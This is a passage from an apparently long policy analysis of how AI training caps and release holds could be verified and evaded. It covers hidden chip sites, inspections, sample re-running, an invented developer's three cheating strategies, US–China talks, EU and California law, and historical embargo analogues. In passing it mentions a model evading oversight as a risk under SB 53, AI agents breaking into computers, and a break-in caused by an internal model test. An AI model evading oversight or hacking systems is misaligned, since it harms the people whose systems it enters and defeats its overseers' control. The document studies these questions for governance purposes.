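How much a hidden site matters depends on the cap. The table shows how long hidden chips would take to reach three limits. It uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that each chip runs at half its top speed in a low-precision format. The two higher limits come from other drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

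| Hidden H100-equivalents | Would satellites find the site if nobody disguised it? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | almost certainly not | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | probably not | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | probably | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | yes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

A developer would need about 32 chips to break a training compute cap of 10^24 FLOP within a year, but about 32,000 to break a cap of 10^27. A strict cap is therefore much harder to enforce than a loose one. But a 10^27 cap would allow models with almost 50 times the training compute of GPT-4, and might not prevent much.

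A violation slightly above a strict cap may not matter either. How far a cheat could exceed the cap matters more. In a year, 1,000 hidden chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, around 30 times Scher and colleagues' limit and somewhat more than it took to train GPT-4. Ten thousand chips could perform ten times as much. These figures leave out failed experiments and the other work that goes into a good model, so a real project would need more chips or more time.

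Deliberate concealment makes all this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Some people worry that states might put data centres under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously studied whether such sites could be detected. Small sites, which satellites can miss, also employ fewer people, so whistleblowers are less likely to expose them.

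### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors can already visit declared sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which include surprise visits, destructive testing of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, aren't yet feasible.

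Inspections could require many staff. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Doing the same at every data centre above 10 megawatts would take roughly 700 to 2,700 inspectors, and covering every site above 0.1 megawatts would take 20,000 to 60,000. Many of these sites contain few or no AI chips, so the real number could be much lower, especially if countries moved their chips to fewer sites. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let its technical body require countries to do so.

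Video checks could reduce how often inspectors need to travel. In an auditor-directed walkthrough, a remote inspector tells someone at the site where to point the camera. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video checks as relatively established but also relatively invasive. Governments could first use them to enforce export rules on chips, and so learn how well they work before an AI treaty depends on them.

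Inspectors also need to distinguish training from running a finished model (*inference*). With 2025 methods, training required much faster connections between chips than inference. Inspectors could measure network traffic, or fit slower cables that permit inference but make large training runs impractical. Reinforcement learning makes the two somewhat harder to distinguish, because a model has to produce many answers before it can learn from them.

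Another check is to have the operator declare what its chips did and then re-run a random sample of that work. If a fraction *f* of the declared work is false and inspectors re-run *n* pieces, the chance that they find at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 20% of the work is false, inspectors who re-run 14 samples have a 96% chance of finding a false one. If only 1% is false, 14 samples give them a 13% chance, and they need about 300 for a 95% chance. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so re-running them could take very little of its computing time. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a false sample when they re-run it.

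Chips could eventually report how they are used, or shut down if their licence isn't renewed. Scher and colleagues, drawing on an estimate from 2024, expect mechanisms secure against capable states to take two to five years to develop. Weaker versions might be ready within months. Until the secure versions exist, either inspectors would need physical access to the chips or the owner would have to switch the chips off.

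### Why internal use is harder

None of this reveals much about why somebody is running a model. A chip does the same kind of calculation whether the model is answering a question from an AI researcher or from a customer. Inspectors could read the questions, but these contain trade secrets and private information. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research.

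This problem could partly be set aside in August 2025, when existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves, but that is harder now. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said in September 2026 that its researchers got 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own. A company that obeys a training cap could therefore use its internal models to find better training methods and get more out of every permitted run.

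People may be the best source of evidence here. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make interviews practical. But auditors could do much less if they couldn't read internal messages or talk freely to employees. Von Arx objected that OpenAI's first assessors lacked this access.

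### One agreement and three ways to cheat

Suppose several developers agree not to train any model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and to withhold each new model from the public for 18 months after its first internal use. During that time they may use the model for safety tests and cyber defence but not for AI research.

One invented member, Birch, has 100,000 H100-equivalents in declared data centres. It could cheat in three ways:

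- Birch could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in its declared data centres, on 20,000 chips for 29 days. It would tell inspectors that the chips were serving customers.
- It could train the same model at a hidden site. With 5,000 chips, worth about $160 million at 2025 prices, this would take about four months.
- It could obey the training cap and secretly use its held model for AI research.

Five times the permitted compute would be worth about a year and a half of improvement in training methods, at a factor of three a year. The table shows what each check would probably find:

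| Check | Forbidden run at a declared site | Forbidden run at a hidden site | Held model used for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates | nothing during the hold | nothing during the hold | nothing |
| Chip records | nothing, the chips are declared | a discrepancy, if records cover those chips | nothing |
| Satellites and power records | little, the site is always busy | probably nothing, at about 5 megawatts | nothing |
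| Network measurements | probably the training run | nothing without access to the site | nothing |
| Re-running samples | very likely the false declarations | nothing without access to the site | nothing, if purpose is all that is false |
| Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers | perhaps | perhaps, though few people may know | the best chance |

If Birch trained the model at its declared site, a fifth of the work it declared for that month would be false, and checking 14 random samples would almost certainly reveal this.

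The hidden site is safer for Birch, but the company still has to run the model somewhere after training it. If Birch moved the model to the declared chips and claimed they were running an older one, inspectors who re-ran samples with the older model would get different answers. Birch would have to keep using its 5,000 hidden chips, which can do only a twentieth of the work of its declared ones.

The release hold makes the hidden run harder to discover, because nobody expects to see the model for 18 months after it is finished, or 22 months after training began. If release were the only way to discover the cheating, members with Gan's payoffs would keep their promise only if their monthly discount factor were at least 0.95.

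Other checks can together deter Birch even if none is very reliable. Suppose chip records and whistleblowers each have an independent 20% chance of exposing the hidden site in time. Together they have a 36% chance, slightly above the 32% that is enough to deter cheating in Gan's two-country model. But the chances may not be independent, because a careful cheat would guard against both.

For the third kind of cheating, the wording of the agreement could matter as much as the technology. Inspectors can't easily tell AI research from safety testing, so the agreement could limit how many chips run held models for any purpose. A held model has no public customers, so almost all of its use is by staff or selected partners. If Birch were allowed 2,000 chips for held models but secretly used 12,000, a tenth of its declared work would be false, and inspectors checking 30 samples would have a 96% chance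 of finding out. Birch could still use its 2,000 permitted chips for AI research instead of defence, and inspectors would probably learn of it only from someone inside the company.

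## What has been agreed so far, and how earlier agreements to withhold technology fared

Governments and companies have adopted none of these proposals. By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and warn each other of serious incidents, and six American companies had signed a page of voluntary safety promises. A few laws require tests and reports. None of these measures limits how capable a model may be or sets a waiting period before release. Nobody has yet tried an agreement that does either, so the best evidence of how long people can jointly withhold a technology comes from older ones.

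### The United States and China

In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In Washington in September, they set up a dialogue and promised a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue is meant to exchange "views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese summary, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), also lists the dialogue and the channel. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI in general.

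Neither text mentions training, compute or release, or explains how the channel will work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo suggests one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. But he thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

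A working channel could make internal models less secret without changing the size of the capability gap. The Hugging Face break-in came from an internal test, so the other government might learn from a report of a similar incident that an unreleased model existed and roughly what it could do.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader agenda on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If this led to common tests, it could eventually lengthen the release lag a little. But when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, the outcome was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called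 for coordination against AI risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, though VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes a larger claim, but the accounts from VOA and Global Times don't support it.

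Neither Trump nor Xi has offered to slow AI development. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Xi's remarks about human control are more favourable to regulation, but they don't commit China to any limit.

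Trump also said in September that the United States led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He gave no basis for the figure. If he is right, an American agreement could keep a gap of about 15 to 22 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index between released and internal models without China's participation, at the recent pace of progress. But Scher and colleagues estimated the lead at about six months, and most of the measured lags are also under a year. A president who believes the lead is long sees less risk in a pause, but also less reason for one.

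He added that he was "not looking to open it up". A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would need Chinese inspectors in American data centres, so his remark rules out that kind of treaty as well as joint research. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

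Chip controls, which China opposes, probably do more than any other American policy to make a large gap possible. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chip controls make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up. This lengthens the follower lag, so American companies could hold a larger gap if they wanted to. The controls are also one of the main reasons China would be reluctant to help maintain a gap.

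### The White House Accord and the G20

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports.

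Unlike most release rules, the accord covers models that nobody outside the company has used. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" and make sure the models don't hack other systems. But no result of this monitoring would oblige a company to stop. A company could comply whether it kept its best model internal for years or released every model as soon as it was ready.

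Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The signatories, which include no Chinese developer, will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. Those meetings are the closest thing the leading American developers have to a forum for negotiating a joint hold on releases, though competition law might stop them, as Alaga and Schuett warned.

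The G20 has so far moved towards lighter rules. At a ministerial meeting in North Carolina in early September, all its members, including China and Russia, backed the Carolina Principles, an American text. The principles ask governments to write rules sector by sector and to avoid creating new regulators, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind raised the need for international standards and oversight at the meeting.

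The principles are due to go to the G20 leaders, who meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December (1news.az, *U.S. State Department names topics of G20 leaders' summit in Miami*, 2026). AI is one of three main subjects, but NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes a programme built around deregulation, energy and innovation. Trump and Xi may meet there again. A limit on releases or training would be a surprising result.

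### Where the laws attach their duties

National and regional laws go further than these international texts, because companies can be fined for breaking them. These laws differ in the stage at which companies' duties begin.

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on companies that put such a model on the European market, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. A recital, which guides interpretation, also excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write research code could probably rely on one of these exemptions, although someone could argue that the code is essential to its next product.

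Some European duties start earlier. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the compute threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers and to require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It could use the second power to hold back a release throughout the EU. That power concerns availability on the market, so the company's staff could keep using the model, at least outside Europe.

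California's SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A limited release therefore normally counts as deployment, so a company that gave a model like Mythos Preview to fifty partners would have to publish a report. But it may publish the report on the day of deployment, so the requirement need not delay the release.

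SB 53 is also more explicit than the European law about internal use. A large developer's published safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively within the company. The developer sends the state the summaries of internal risk described earlier, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Under these provisions, a company can still use a model it is worried about, as long as it follows its own framework and reports honestly.

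The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have restricted some internal use of frontier models. It banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it counted a developer's own use as deployment, except use needed to develop or test the model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes, and the final law follows California's reporting rules much more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

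| Instrument | Status | What it requires at release | What it requires for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | political agreement | nothing | nothing, though incidents may have to be reported |
| White House Accord | voluntary | nothing specific | monitoring, audits and board oversight |
| Carolina Principles | backed by ministers, awaiting leaders | nothing | nothing |
| EU AI Act | law | tests, risk reduction and documents | little, apart from early notification |
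| California's SB 53 | law | a public report, by launch day | a safety framework and regular summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | law from January 2027 | similar to California's | similar to California's |

Laws that impose duties when a company releases a model may lengthen the delay before release without affecting internal use, because the extra work delays access for customers but not for staff. A company that never releases a model avoids the duties, which gives it a small extra reason to keep the model internal.

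So far these rules seem to have had almost no effect on release dates. The Centre for the Governance of AI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model as of May 2026. Companies do most of the required testing anyway, and the report California requires doesn't have to come before the launch. It is too early to say how the Commission will use its new enforcement powers.

The other half of the expectation is roughly right for Europe but wrong for California. When Anthropic used Model 2 internally without selling it, SB 53 didn't require a public launch report, but it did require the company to assess the risks. American law lacks a power to act on such an assessment. The export-control order of June 2026 shows that a government can improvise that power, though on disputed legal grounds.

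### Seven months of silence about a chip flaw

Meltdown and Spectre were design flaws in computer processors. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions it will need next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its fast memory. Researchers found that a malicious program could use those traces to read data it wasn't authorized to access, such as another user's passwords. Meltdown affected nearly all of Intel's recent processors, while versions of Spectre worked on chips from Intel, AMD and Arm.

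Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, told the three chip companies on 1 June 2017. Over the following months, the group that knew grew to include Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some developers of Linux, an operating system whose code is public. They agreed to say nothing until 9 January 2018 so they could prepare repairs.

The secret came out because Linux developers had to post their repairs in public, and outsiders noticed that they were rushing through a large change that would slow computers down. On 26 December an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list why his company's chips didn't need the change, and his explanation more or less described the flaw. The Register, a technology news site, published the story on 2 January, and the companies disclosed everything the next day. The embargo had lasted 216 days, six fewer than planned.

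This is encouraging for anyone who wants rivals to withhold something together. Several of the world's largest technology companies kept quiet for about 31 weeks without a treaty or an inspector, longer than the 24-week head start for defenders that worked best in Landolt and colleagues' game. It helped that the companies had agreed on an end date and a purpose, and that the purpose was nearly fulfilled when the news broke.

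They also had almost nothing to gain by cheating. A company that revealed the flaw early would have exposed its own customers to attack and earned no money from it. In the repeated game described earlier, the difference between *d* and *c* was close to zero, so sustaining cooperation required hardly any patience. An AI company has more to gain from breaking a release hold, because it gets to sell the best product on the market.

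A leak also does less damage to a lead in AI. The flaw was an idea that others could use once they knew it, and an outside researcher had shown a working attack within a day of The Register's story. Someone who learns that a company has a remarkable unreleased model still has to find the chips and train one. Outsiders do discover withheld models in a similar way, however, because a company has to use a model to benefit from it. They learned about OpenAI's mathematics model from its results.

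The embargo caused resentment among those who weren't told. Many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws at the same time as the public, and had to rush repairs that their larger competitors had been preparing for months. Intel told American lawmakers that it hadn't warned the government's computer emergency team before the leak, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had warned some Chinese customers. Any agreement on limited release has to specify who counts as a defender, because companies left to choose may favour their biggest customers.

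### A secret lead at GCHQ

Several teams found Meltdown independently in the same year. Any secret lead can be lost this way, and the history of cryptography has an example with well-documented dates.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. With public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message using a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient can decrypt it. James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that this was possible in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then found practical methods. GCHQ classified their work and shared it with its American counterpart, the NSA.

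| Result | At GCHQ | Published by outsiders | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| Encryption based on large prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| A way to agree on a key over an open line | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |

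The outsiders, academics in California and Massachusetts, solved the same problems without a leak, a spy or a product to copy, and without knowing that GCHQ had solved them first. In 1974, Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had worked out a cruder way to agree on a key, so GCHQ's actual lead on that problem may have been less than a year.

GCHQ didn't acknowledge its discovery until December 1997. If we treat the discovery like a model, its release lag was almost 28 years, but the follower lag fell to zero in 1976 or 1977. For the last two decades of that period, the secret gave GCHQ no lead. Alder, the invented company in the first section, had the same problem after Cedar overtook it.

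The case also shows that a lead is worth little if its owner can't use it. Computers of the early 1970s were too slow and expensive to make the new methods practical, and GCHQ seems not to have used the methods significantly before outsiders published them. AI companies use their internal models heavily, so a lead of a few months may be worth more to them than a lead of several years was to GCHQ.

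A lead in frontier AI should be easier to keep than a lead in cryptography in one respect. A few people with pencil and paper could work out public-key cryptography, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which governments can count and restrict. However, only a handful of people in the world were working on the problem Ellis solved, while many well-funded companies are working on the same problems as Anthropic and OpenAI and know from published results roughly what is possible.

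GCHQ's experience therefore applies best to training methods. If a company's lead comes mainly from a better algorithm, a release hold does little to protect it, because rivals are likely to think of the same algorithm. For example, DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1's release, despite OpenAI's early secrecy about o1.

### CoCom and the Soviet computer lag

The United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its member states refused to sell products that everyone knew about, whereas in the two cases above a few organisations kept a discovery secret. By the end, CoCom had seventeen members, including Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

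Members kept common lists of goods that none of them would sell to the East without the others' consent. CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone, and each government enforced the lists through its own laws. European members wanted more trade than the Americans did, and the committee shortened the lists considerably in 1954 and 1958. CoCom nevertheless lasted until 31 March 1994.

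For most of that time the Soviet Union stayed years behind in computing. IBM began delivering its System/360 computers in 1965, and the Soviet bloc's first copies went into production around 1972. In the 1980s, American estimates of the lag in computers and chips ranged from a few years to more than ten, depending on the product.

It is much harder to say how much of this lag CoCom caused, because no one can observe how Soviet computing would have developed without the embargo. In *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979), Seymour Goodman stressed how far the Soviet economic system itself held computing back. The Soviet Union also got around the embargo by theft and smuggling, which probably shortened the lag. CoCom shows that a coalition can maintain an embargo for 45 years while its target stays behind, but it is weaker evidence that the embargo caused the lag.

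The best-known violation took years to discover. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the computers that controlled them. Deliveries began around the end of 1982. In December 1985 an employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom. Japan's first investigation found nothing wrong, and the case became public only in 1987. The decisive evidence came from an insider, as in the invented case of Birch. With the payoffs in Gan's example, a member that expected to go undetected for three years would keep its promise only if its monthly discount factor were at least 0.97.

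The most useful lesson for AI is that CoCom could restrict computers because nearly every country that made good ones belonged to it. Advanced chips are similar today because companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control most of the hard steps in making them. Finished AI models are different because China's are months behind the best, whereas Soviet computers were years behind. Chinese developers also give many of their models away.

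In 1976 a Pentagon task force led by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments advised the government to worry less about finished products and more about design and manufacturing know-how, because buyers learn faster from the people who make a product than from the product itself. By this reasoning, training methods and model weights need more protection than a service that answers questions. Distillation weakens the argument, because a rival can learn a good deal by training a model on the answers.

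Unlike a release hold, CoCom kept technology only from a rival bloc. IBM could sell its best computers to customers in America, Western Europe and Japan, so the embargo created no gap between what the makers had and what their own public could buy. Like today's chip controls, it lengthened the follower lag but not the release lag. CoCom's record therefore supports the view that a coalition can hold back a rival bloc, but it is almost no evidence about whether companies would withhold their best product from everyone for years.

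Even the narrower embargo was expensive. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 1987 that the American economy had lost about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985 because of export controls. The member countries gave up sales only in the East, a small part of their market, while a release hold would make AI companies give up sales of their best models everywhere.
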